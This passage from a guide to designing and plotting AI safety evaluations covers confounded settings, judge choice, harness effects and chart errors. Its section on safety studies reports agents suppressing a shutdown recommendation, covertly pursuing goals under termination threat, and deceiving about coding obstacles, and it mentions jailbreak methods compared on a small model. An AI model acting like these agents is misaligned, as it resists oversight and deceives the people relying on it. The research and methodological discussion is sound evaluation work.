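| 1.0, off | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.0 | 12.5% |
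| 0.3, off | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.0 | 13.3% |
| 1.0, on | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 | 16.7% |
| 0.3, on | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 | 16.7% |

The prompt removes between an eighth and a sixth of the failures in every row. On a ratio scale the interaction almost disappears, and what remains is in the opposite direction, with the prompt working slightly better when reasoning is on. Both descriptions are accurate, because a prompt that prevents about a seventh of failures will prevent fewer of them when there are fewer failures to begin with.

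A team needs the reduction in percentage points to forecast incidents, but should look at the ratio to learn whether reasoning interferes with the prompt. A claim that settings interact is incomplete unless it states the scale.

Some interactions exist on every scale. If the new prompt lowered the failure rate with reasoning off but raised it with reasoning on, the two effects would have opposite signs whichever scale was used. These reversals matter most in practice, because the team would need to know whether reasoning will be on before choosing the prompt.

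### When only the two end configurations exist

Most teams don't have the full grid. If this team had run only the first and last configurations, it could still conclude that the changes together reduced failures on these requests. That would be enough for a reviewer who only has to decide whether to ship all the changes together.

Comparing only the two end configurations would not show how much each of the three changes contributed to the 6.0-point drop. The prompt might have produced the entire drop or none of it. It might also have raised the failure rate to 9% before the other two changes brought it down to 2%. Collecting ten times as many responses under the two end configurations would measure the total drop more precisely but would not separate the effects of the three changes.

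The team can test the announcement with one extra configuration that restores the old prompt and keeps every other setting new. This configuration produces 24 failures per 1,000 responses, compared with 20 with the new prompt. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of about ±1.3 if the responses are independent. This rules out the claim that the prompt produced most of the drop, at least when the prompt changes last. It doesn't show that the prompt helps at all, because detecting a difference this small would take around 21,000 independent responses per configuration.

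If the company is considering adopting the new prompt without the other changes, the better extra run is the new prompt with everything else old. Doing both extra runs is better still. The four configurations then form a 2 × 2 grid, with the prompt as one factor and temperature and reasoning together as the other. In this grid, the new prompt lowers the failure rate by 1.0 point in one comparison and 0.4 in the other. The average of 0.7 is close to the 0.72 estimated from eight configurations. However, the team can't tell how much of the remaining drop comes from temperature and how much from reasoning.

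To assess the effect of all three settings, many researchers run an ablation, removing one component at a time from the final configuration. Here, separately undoing the changes to the prompt, temperature and reasoning adds back 0.4, 0.5 and 4.5 points. These sum to 5.4, close to the total difference of 6.0, so the method works fairly well in this case.

Ablation, which removes one component at a time, fails badly when components overlap. For example, if a product's filter and safety prompt stop the same requests, its failure rate might be 8% with neither and 2% with either one or both. Removing only the filter or only the prompt would change nothing, so an ablation would make both look useless, but removing both would return the rate to 8%. Adding each component alone would instead credit each with the full 6-point reduction. If two components work only in combination, removing either one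 loses the whole benefit, while adding either one alone shows no benefit.

### Two attacks that swapped places

Published comparisons often change several settings at once. As part of their study of judges, Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on two attack methods, rewriting and DeepInception. They tested both against Vicuna 7B, a small open model, with 50 harmful requests and the rubric judge.

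| Setup | Rewriting | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% (5 searches of up to 5 rounds) | 32% (1 response) |
| Revised | 16% (1 search of up to 5 rounds) | 66% (5 responses) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind in the revised setup, which allows each method at most five candidate responses per request. For rewriting, the number of separate searches fell along with the number of responses, and Nguyen and colleagues state that the experiment can't separate the two effects. They don't claim that rewriting had led only because it got more attempts. Running fewer searches may itself matter, because each revision in a search builds on earlier results.

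For DeepInception, only the number of responses changed, so its rise from 32% to 66% can be attributed fairly confidently to the extra attempts. That rise alone would have brought it about level with the original rewriting attack, at 33 successful requests against 32. Almost all of DeepInception's 50-point lead after the reversal comes from the rewriting attack's fall from 64% to 16%, which has two possible causes.

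A useful extra run would be five searches of one round each, which would keep the limit of five responses but restore the original number of searches. If it scored well above 16%, the way the responses were divided into searches and rounds would be a likely reason for the fall. The two methods would still use unequal resources, because rewriting makes additional model calls to revise and assess its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment only once, though a fall from 32 successes to 8 is too large to be explained by the choice of 50 requests.

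### Judge model and judge prompt changed together

Zhang's main experiment used 12 judge prompts with one judge model. A second experiment divided the same 12 prompts among three judge models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got four prompts that asked for a claim-by-claim assessment, MiniMax M2 got four that asked for one overall verdict, and GLM-5 got the remaining four, which were worded more harshly. On average, GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, MiniMax 8.6% and Sonnet 7.9%.

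GLM-5 therefore looks like the strictest judge and Sonnet like the most lenient. But each judge model had its own prompts, and Zhang describes the design as partially confounded. Her main experiment happens to contain the missing comparison, because Sonnet had already judged with all 12 prompts. Averaging its published rates over the six tested models gives:

| Prompts | Judge in the second experiment | Sonnet with the same prompts |
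|---|---|---|
| Harsher wordings | GLM-5: 14.2% | 17.0% |
| Overall verdict, other wordings | MiniMax M2: 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Claim by claim, other wordings | Sonnet: 7.9% | 7.8% |

With matching prompts, Sonnet is stricter than either of the other judges. GLM-5 seemed stricter at first because it had the harsh prompts. The two figures in the last row are about equal, as they should be if the method works.

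It is unclear whether MiniMax is a more lenient judge than GLM-5, because the two never used the same prompt. Both flag rates are about 3 points below Sonnet's, which suggests that the two are equally strict. But GLM-5 flags 84% as many responses as Sonnet and MiniMax 74%, which suggests that MiniMax is more lenient. The answer depends on whether differences between judges stay constant across prompts in points or as a ratio, which the data can't show.

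Confounding can also hide an effect. The average range across the 12 prompts was 11.4 points with three judge models and 13.4 with Sonnet alone, although three judges should spread the results more widely than one. A likely explanation is that the harshest prompts went to a judge more lenient than Sonnet, so the two effects partly cancelled out. This experiment is therefore weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that rewording the prompt matters about as much as changing the judge model, though the conclusion may be true.

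### A model that scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The same problem arises in capability tests. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Its score measures how efficiently a model solves the games compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact the conversation when it gets too long.

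The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, which was "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. ARC Prize published the whole grid, so readers can compare the harnesses at the same effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
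| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

At maximum effort the gap is 35.9 points, close to the 37.2 between the headline scores, so the mismatch in effort had little effect on this comparison. Readers can tell this only from the other rows.

The effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness and 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. The model already scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter without reasoning, which leaves almost no room to improve, so the small gain there doesn't show that reasoning has stopped mattering. Maximum effort removes 42% of the shortfall from a perfect score in the Standard harness and 58% in the Provider Adapter. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the differences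 of a point or two in the third column may be due to chance.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 of the 92 points in the outlets' comparison come from changing the harness and the effort level.

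Two months earlier, OpenAI had shown how much the harness can matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Those figures can't stand in for the missing configuration in the comparison with Astra, because that comparison used a private set of games.

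The title is accurate about the two settings together. OpenAI's explanation of why each should help is plausible. Without retained reasoning, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and without compaction it could no longer see its oldest moves. However, there is no score with only one setting on, so a developer who can enable only one doesn't know which to pick. OpenAI's version also limits the conversation to 175,000 tokens, while the official harness allows 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly equivalent for these games because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token. Running each setting alone, with the same limit throughout, would show which one helps more and keep the difference in limits from affecting the comparison.

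### Safety studies that varied conditions independently

Researchers can avoid most of this confounding by planning for it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied what leads AI agents to take actions that people haven't approved, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the agent down. They chose 12 features of the agent's situation, including whether the system prompt gave the agent a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted, whether the agent faced replacement, and how much irrelevant material it had to read.

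For each run, a program chose the value of every feature independently and at random, so runs with and without a goal conflict had, on average, the same mix of other features. The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, and the models took an unsanctioned action in 21% of the runs.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action by some factor. They prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a far bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with the humans' goals, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Where a goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on one model in one workplace, the effect was in the expected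 direction 92% of the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues also estimated how much of the behaviour was strategic. They counted six features as strategic, such as threats and goal conflicts, and six as non-strategic, such as the date and the style of the instructions. They fitted the regression with neither group, with each group alone and with both, and measured how much the fit improved. To use invented numbers, if the strategic features improved it by 60 units alone, the others by 50 and both together by 100, the strategic features would contribute 60 when added first and 50 when added last, an average of 55% of the total. This is the Shapley value again, and it needs only four fits because the features are in two groups. The real share was slightly above half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

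That share depends on which features the researchers thought of and how strongly they implemented them. They admit it isn't clear whether half is a high or low share.

The regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a goal conflict multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the model also faces replacement. In the few cases where the researchers checked the fit, an expanded version of the regression explained roughly half of what the settings could in principle explain, and interactions may account for some of the rest. The results show one interaction, in which the newest Claude models reacted especially strongly to goal conflict in a single workplace. There, they often asked the user for clarification when they should have sent an urgent email. The researchers suspect the reason may be harmless, since asking first is sensible when people disagree.

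A smaller crossed study shows an interaction more directly. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their users don't share. It covered all four combinations of with or without a long-term goal and with or without pressure, such as a threat to terminate the agent's contract. With neither, the scheming rate ranged from 21.7% to 31.9% depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. A goal alone brought the rate to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference. The goal clearly matters more than the pressure, as far as the measurements can be trusted.

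Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if researchers adjust a test until it produces bad behaviour and then remove one ingredient, the rate will probably fall whatever the ingredient was, because the original version's high rate was partly luck. To reduce this bias, they tuned their own tests on random mixtures of features rather than on one promising combination. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in a version that included the long-term goal and a hint about how to pursue it. Some of the drop when the goal is removed therefore comes from this selection, although selection is unlikely to explain a gap of around 50 points.

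Their judge is a bigger concern. It counts reasoning about objectives beyond the immediate task as a sign of scheming, so giving the agent such an objective could by itself raise the rate. In a check against human labels, the judge's accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and its recall was 100%. These three figures are possible together only if the judge labelled every example as scheming. The check therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognise innocent behaviour, the ability that matters most for interpreting the condition with no goal and no pressure.

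### Differences that nobody planned

Even in a careful grid, changing one setting may unintentionally change other things. If one token limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, turning reasoning on leaves less room for the answer, so the model may look safer only because more responses are cut off. Comparing the share of cut-off responses in each configuration would reveal this. Some providers also ignore or reject a chosen temperature when reasoning is on, in which case the settings in half of the team's grid would not match their labels.

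Default settings vary between models. In their main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues ran Vicuna and Llama 2 at temperature 0.8 and Qwen3 at 0.6, and other sampling settings also differed. Vicuna had the highest failure rate under all three judges, but the researchers do not say why, because the models also differ in design and training.

The service used to reach a model can also affect the measured failure rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reached the Gemini and Llama models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various providers, and had occasional problems with the format of tool calls. If a badly formatted call prevents an agent from acting, the evaluator could easily record the run as safe.

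About 6% of their runs also failed to complete. Nearly all of the errors came from outside infrastructure, and they came in bursts during which every new run failed. If a team ran all its old-prompt responses on Monday and all its new-prompt responses on Tuesday, it could not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of an outage or a silent model update between the two. Running the configurations in random order spreads such events evenly across them without requiring more runs. Requesting a dated model version, where the provider offers one, also helps because the model behind a general name can change.

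Safety filters are easy to overlook because they often sit outside the model. OpenAI's launch page for Astra specifies that Sol's 48% rate of going beyond the authorised target was "without production safeguards". The same sentence gives 0% for Astra but doesn't specify whether its safeguards were on. If they were, some of the gap could come from the filters rather than the models, so a reader should find out before crediting Astra's training.

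Published tables can also include results from settings that customers can't use. According to TNW, OpenAI changed Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially for Sol, and the company said it was looking into reverting the change.

### Comparing each model at its own settings

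Giving every model identical settings is one way to avoid confounding. OpenAI argues against this for ARC-AGI-3 because it trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a harness without these features tests the models under conditions that few of their users experience. It recommends relying on tests that match the settings in its products.

According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. The site adds that one point of dispute was whether the official harness used an older type of interface that lacked certain features. A shared setup can suit some models better than others, even unintentionally.

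The same setting may also affect different models differently. Reasoning effort has no common unit, so two companies' models set to "high" may do very different amounts of reasoning. A temperature of 0.3 can make one model's outputs nearly deterministic while another's still vary a lot.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them separately because they measure different things. Its Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. This approach seems right for safety tests too, if there is money for both.

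For a customer choosing between two finished assistants, the most relevant comparison is between the products as sold, each with its own system prompt, reasoning level and filters. If one assistant fails less often because it has a better filter, the customer still benefits. But this comparison doesn't show which model would be safer inside the customer's own software, where the filter may be missing and the system prompt will be different. It also doesn't show what happens when an attacker gets past the filter, or which company is better at training safe models.

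Models are harder to compare fairly at their best settings than at their defaults, because somebody has to search for the best settings, and a developer will usually search longer for its own model than for a competitor's. Each model should get the same search budget and a final test on requests not used in the search, and the search has to count wrongful refusals as well as failures. An evaluator worried about attackers should instead compare the models' worst reachable configurations.

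If the same model comes out safer both when the models share settings and when each uses its defaults, the claim that it is safer has decent support. If the order changes, as it easily can when settings interact, the evaluator has to state which settings the claim applies to. An evaluator who can run only one comparison should choose the one closest to how the reader will use the model.

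## Plots of failure rates

No single plot can show everything in the team's eight failure rates and the 8,000 labelled responses used to calculate them. A release reviewer who wants to know how often each configuration fails needs a different plot from an engineer who wants to find the requests that cause the failures.

### Failure rates of a few configurations

For up to about a dozen configurations, few plots work better than a dot plot with intervals. Each configuration gets its own row, the horizontal axis shows the failure rate starting from zero, and a thin line through each dot shows the 95% interval. If responses to the same request are as similar as in the earlier example, the line runs from 5.4% to 11.7% for the team's 8.0% rate and from 0.9% to 4.3% for its 2.0% rate. Printing the count beside each dot, such as "80 of 1,000", lets readers check the rate.

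An unlabelled error bar could show a standard error, a 95% interval or a standard deviation. For the 2.0% configuration, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, the 95% interval extends about 1.6 points on either side, and the standard deviation of the 200 requests' failure rates is 11.5 points. A reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will think the measurement is twice as precise as it is. The caption should name the type of interval and state whether it accounts for repeated responses to the same request.

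Bars can also show a failure rate, but the filled area may distort how people read the interval. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* cites a study in which viewers rated values inside a bar as more likely than values equally far above its end. If people read intervals the same way, they will underestimate the chance that the true failure rate is higher than measured. The paper also cites research in which one in five people thought the end of a bar marked the maximum of the data when it marked the average. Both findings concern averages of continuous data, not intervals on failure rates, so the case for using dots instead of bars is plausible but unproven.

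Dots with intervals are a poor way to show whether two configurations differ, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, as they did in the paired comparison of reasoning off and on.

Plotting the difference itself solves this. Each comparison gets a row, the horizontal axis shows the change in percentage points, and a vertical line marks zero. The effect of turning reasoning on appears as a dot at −5.0 with a line from −8.3 to −1.7, entirely below zero. The effect of the new prompt at temperature 1.0 with reasoning off appears as a dot at −1.0, with a line from about −3.3 to 1.3 if the responses are independent. The axis needs a label such as "fewer failures" on its left side, because readers otherwise can't tell which rate the team subtracted from which. The two original rates should appear beside each row.

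### The charts at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, and two of its bar charts were wrong in different ways.

The numbers on the coding chart were correct, but some of the bars were the wrong height. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 30.8% for GPT-4o. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, pointed out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and that a bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%. At a glance, GPT-5 seemed far ahead of o3, though the gap was under 6 points.

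The deception chart's bars were drawn correctly, but GPT-5's label was wrong. The labels for "coding deception" were 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. The article also reports that the corrected chart on OpenAI's website gave GPT-5 16.5%. Dividing 47.4 by 16.5 gives 2.9, which fits the bars in the video.

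OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, supports the correction. It reports deception rates of 0.17 for GPT-5's reasoning version and 0.47 for o3 on coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. The same slide compared the two models on questions about images that had been removed. PC Gamer found those bars proportional to their labels of 9% and 86.7%, which also appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

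Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the bars were wrong on one slide and the numbers on another, and that people had been working late and were very tired. The article says that the charts made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was. The corrected figure suggests that the model looked worse than it was to anyone who read the label, because 50.0% is three times the rate that OpenAI measured and slightly worse than o3's.

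Comparing each bar's height with its label would have caught both errors, and generating the heights and labels from the same data file would probably have prevented them. The system card's text also contains an error. It swaps the sycophancy scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5's faster version, so the model it describes as nearly three times better has the worse score. The table below the text lists the scores correctly.

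A bar chart can plot scores accurately without showing how many tasks they cover. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, and PC Gamer reports that some observers questioned the omission of the other 23 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been about 71% if it had failed all 23 and 76% if it had solved them all, so its 0.4-point lead could have disappeared if those tasks had been included.

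### Where the axis starts

A bar's length represents its value, so cutting off the bottom of the axis distorts the comparison. If the team started its axis at 6%, the bar for 8.0% would be twice as long as the one for 7.0%. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a television chart in which one bar is six times as tall as another for a tax rate only 13% higher. Plotting software can cut off the axis automatically, and *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* (2014) warns that the resulting chart can be visually misleading even though its labels are correct.

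Guides disagree more about whether the axis must start at zero for lines and dots, because these show values by position. Some allow any line chart to start near the lowest value, some allow this only for time series, and others recommend starting at zero unless that would hide an important change. Correll and colleagues also show that a zero baseline can mislead, using a magazine's chart of global temperature that started at 0 degrees Fahrenheit and made a century of warming look flat. A rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.4% would also look flat on an axis from 0% to 100%.

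Correll and colleagues tested how truncating a chart's axis affects readers. They showed people bar and line charts online and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. In the first experiment, each person rated 48 charts. The axis started at 0, 25% or 50%, and the first and last values differed by 12.5% or 25%. Across the experiments, truncation made effects look larger in both kinds of chart, even when the design clearly showed that part of the axis was missing.

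In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (2026), a study of young adults in vocational education, many participants noticed that a bar chart's axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it, and only a few connected it to the mismatch between the bars and the values. This suggests why a visible signal that an axis is truncated may not help readers.

*Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion about line charts. The study randomly assigned American adults to read that an invented bird, the Bluebeak, was either endangered or invasive. Each person then saw a chart of its rising numbers, with a vertical axis that started either at zero or two standard deviations below the mean. The analysis included 247 of the 313 people who began. People who saw the axis starting at zero estimated the increase at 17% on average in the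 endangered story and 22% in the invasive one, compared with 28% and 29% for those who saw the truncated axis. The paper gives the true increase as about 16% in one passage and 19.4% in another.

The chart misled people about the size of the increase in the study by Driessen and colleagues, although they conclude that people may be less susceptible to misleading graphs than experts thought. They base this on the axis having no significant effect once their statistical model included graph literacy, measured on a four-question test. But that model lets the effect of the axis vary with literacy, so the coefficient they tested describes somebody who scored zero. For somebody with the average score of about 1.7, the model still gives an effect of 9 percentage points, the same as without graph literacy. They also excluded 41 people with extreme estimates, which could have hidden part of the effect.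 The chart had much less influence on whether people thought the trend was good or bad, shifting opinions by about 0.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.86 for the story.

Other research gives conflicting advice on the best axis range. Correll and colleagues cite experiments by Witt in which people judged effect sizes most accurately when the axis covered about 1.5 standard deviations, with no significant difference between bars and lines. That rule is hard to apply to failure rates. At a rate of 8%, a single safe-or-unsafe result has a standard deviation of 27 points, so the axis would cover about 41 points, and a difference between 8% and 7% would be barely visible.

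The evidence is good enough to rule out bar charts whose axis starts above zero. It doesn't settle where the axis should start for dots and lines, so the team should start it at zero and add a second, enlarged panel if an important difference is too small to see. Correll and colleagues recommend choosing the axis range based on how large a difference would matter. For a safety team, that might be the smallest increase in failure rate that would block a release.

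### Safe shares, unsafe shares and zero failures

The team could instead plot the share of safe responses, which is 92% for the first configuration and 98% for the last. With the axis starting at zero, the second bar is only about 7% longer than the first. Plotted as unsafe shares, the same results are 8% and 2%, so the first bar is four times as long as the second. The difference is 6 points either way, but the unsafe share is usually the better choice because it makes changes in rare failures easier to see.

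OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports the safe share, under the name "not_unsafe". On adversarial prompts about violence, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.999 and o3 scored 0.992. The unsafe shares are therefore 0.1% and 0.8%, an eightfold difference that is easy to miss when comparing the safe shares. The eightfold figure is itself uncertain, because rounding alone allows a ratio anywhere from about 5 to 17, and the table gives no counts. A plot of unsafe shares with intervals would show both the apparent improvement and its uncertainty.

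A chart that mixes measures where lower is better with ones where higher is better can be even more confusing. The card's table of deception results puts three deception rates in the same columns as a score for correctly declining unanswerable questions. In a bar chart of these results, GPT-5's bar would be shorter than o3's for the three deception rates and longer for the score, although GPT-5 did better on all four. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (2026) gives a similar example of a steeply rising line that suggests growth although it plots errors. Every axis label should therefore show which direction is safer.

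A logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, is useful when failure rates range from 8% down to 0.01%. It doesn't suit bars, because it has no zero for them to start from. If the axis starts at 1%, the bar for 8% is three times as long as the bar for 2%, but if the axis starts at 0.1%, it is only about one and a half times as long.

A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so the team should plot a configuration with no observed failures at its upper limit, using an open symbol and an arrow pointing down. Some software silently drops zeros, which removes the safest configurations from the plot. If the team replaces zero with a tiny number such as 0.001%, the choice of number determines how safe the configuration looks. For no failures in 200 independent responses, the arrow starts at 1.5%. This is above the dot for a configuration with 3 failures in 1,000, so the legend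 must explain that the arrow marks a limit and that the true rate may be far below it.

### Combinations of settings and ordered settings

A heat map can show failure rates for every combination of two settings with several values each. One setting forms the rows, the other forms the columns, and darker cells have higher failure rates. The 36-configuration attack grid described earlier would suit this format. On Mistral-7B, most of the successes came from six configurations that shared one value, and these would appear as a single dark row or column.

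Each cell in a heatmap should contain the count, such as "81/100", as well as a colour, because people judge shades poorly and colour can't show uncertainty. A cell with 1 failure in 10 responses has the same colour as one with 100 in 1,000, though the first rate could easily be several times too high or too low.

The team varies three settings, so it needs two panels, one with reasoning off and one with reasoning on. Each panel has the system prompts as rows and the temperatures as columns. Both panels need the same colour range. If the software scales each panel separately, the 8.0% cell in one and the 3.0% cell in the other will both be the darkest colour, which will hide the effect of reasoning, by far the largest in the sweep.

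A heat map of configurations by harm category also shows differences that an average hides. In the earlier example, the team's 8% failure rate combined 4% on fraud with 20% on weapons. An average would also hide the range in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, where one model's safety scores run from 0.822 for harassment to 0.959 for self-harm. The GPT-5 card splits coding deception by type of obstacle. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 types, and a single bar for the overall rate would not show the exception.

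A dark cell still needs investigation before anyone calls the category dangerous. The same model in the GPT-5.5 card scored 0.868 for hate, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate disallowed text, which don't violate its policies. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. Any plot of such rates should include this warning in its caption.

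A line between two points implies that values in between exist and that the failure rate changes gradually across them. This makes sense for temperature, reasoning budget or the number of attempts. System prompts and judges have no natural order, so rearranging them could turn a rising line into a falling one. Each measured value should have a visible dot with an interval, because the line between dots contains no data. If only two temperatures were tested, for example, the failure rate at any temperature between them hasn't been measured.

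Scores can rise and fall across ordered settings such as reasoning effort. In the ARC-AGI-3 results for the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning. A line drawn only between the lowest and highest effort levels would not show this dip. The slope between neighbouring effort levels also means little, because nobody knows whether "low" and "medium" are as far apart as "medium" and "high".

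Line plots help readers spot interactions. The team can put reasoning off and on along the horizontal axis and draw one line for each prompt at temperature 1.0. The interaction readers see depends on the vertical axis, because the lines move closer together on a linear axis, which shows differences in percentage points, but slightly apart on a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios.

### Repeated attempts and individual requests

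A reader worried about persistent attackers needs the any-of-*k* rate plotted against the number of attempts. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts are evenly spaced. The interval around the curve should come from resampling whole requests.

With five responses per request, the team can draw this curve only from one attempt to five. Any extension beyond that is a prediction and should be dashed. The curve is flat at 8% if the 80 failures under the first configuration came from 16 requests that failed every time, but it rises by 8 percentage points per attempt, from 8% to 40%, if they came from 80 requests that failed once each.

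This curve can never fall, so a steady climb doesn't mean that the model is deteriorating or that an attacker is learning. The useful comparison is with a curve for the unmodified requests under the same configuration. Which attack looks best can also depend on where the horizontal axis ends, because two curves may cross, as they did by the 15th attempt in one of the earlier experiments. An evaluator who expects attackers to try 100 times should extend the axis to at least 100 attempts.

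A histogram of failure rates for individual requests shows what lies behind the curve. The horizontal axis is the number of unsafe responses out of five, and the vertical axis is the number of requests. Two invented versions of the first configuration, both with a failure rate of 8%, look completely different:

| Unsafe responses out of 5 | 16 requests always fail | Every request fails 8% of the time |
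|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184 requests | About 132 requests |
| 1 | 0 | About 57 |
| 2 | 0 | About 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | About 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 |

In the first case, an engineer can read the 16 requests and try to fix them. In the second, all requests are equally likely to fail, and it is only by chance that some had two or three unsafe responses and others had none. An engineer who studied only the ten requests with two failures would be looking for a pattern that doesn't exist. Drawing the expected counts for equal failure probabilities behind the real histogram guards against this mistake.

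Under the 2.0% configuration, the bar at zero would make the others almost invisible, because 193 of the 200 requests had no failures and the other bars contain one or two requests each. The team can print the 193 as text and plot only the seven that had failures. It shouldn't label the 193 "safe requests", because a request that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of producing no failures in five tries.

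Chouldechova and colleagues show the one-shot and any-of-49 rates in one panel and the histograms in another beside it. With 49 responses per request, their histograms have much finer steps than the team's could have.

### Failures against wrongful refusals

A reader choosing a configuration to deploy has to see how many more wrongful refusals come with each reduction in failures. The team can plot the wrongful refusal rate on the horizontal axis and the failure rate on the vertical axis, with one labelled dot per configuration. The bottom left corner is best. Each dot needs a horizontal and a vertical interval, because the two rates come from different requests.

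A configuration is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose the team has now measured wrongful refusals for the whole sweep:

| Prompt, temperature, reasoning | Failures | Wrongful refusals | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 1.0, off | 8.0% | 3% | Yes |
| New, 1.0, off | 7.0% | 9% | Yes |
| Old, 0.3, off | 7.5% | 3% | No |
| New, 0.3, off | 6.5% | 9% | Yes |
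| Old, 1.0, on | 3.0% | 4% | Yes |
| New, 1.0, on | 2.5% | 10% | Yes |
| Old, 0.3, on | 2.4% | 4% | No |
| New, 0.3, on | 2.0% | 10% | No |

The plot would show the five dominated configurations in grey. Among the other three, cutting failures from 7.5% to 2.4% raises wrongful refusals by 1 percentage point, while cutting failures by a further 0.4 points raises wrongful refusals by another 6. The team might well decide that the old prompt with reasoning on is best, a conclusion they would not have reached from the failure rates alone.

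Whether one configuration dominates another is an estimate, like everything else in the table. The old prompt at 1.0 with reasoning on is dominated because 3.0% is higher than 2.4%, but chance could easily produce that gap, so it would be premature to discard the configuration. The undominated dots also tend to be those whose measured rates look better than their true rates by chance. Cost and speed may matter too. Reasoning costs more per response, and a configuration that is dominated on the two plotted measures might be the cheapest.

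The measures on a plot's two axes should cover comparable responses. *Introducing GPT‑5* plots safety against helpfulness, but measures helpfulness only "given safe responses". Each model's helpfulness is therefore measured on a different set of answers, so a model that answers safely only on easy requests could look more helpful than it is.

A filter produces a whole curve instead of one dot. It gives every response a risk score, and the operator blocks responses above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more unsafe responses and more harmless ones. Suppose the team adds an invented filter to its first configuration:

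| Blocking threshold | Unsafe responses that get through | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The team can calculate the rates at every other threshold from the saved scores, without collecting new responses. It can then find the threshold at which wrongful refusals reach 4% and compare the failure rate there with the 2.4% that the old prompt achieves with reasoning on and temperature 0.3.

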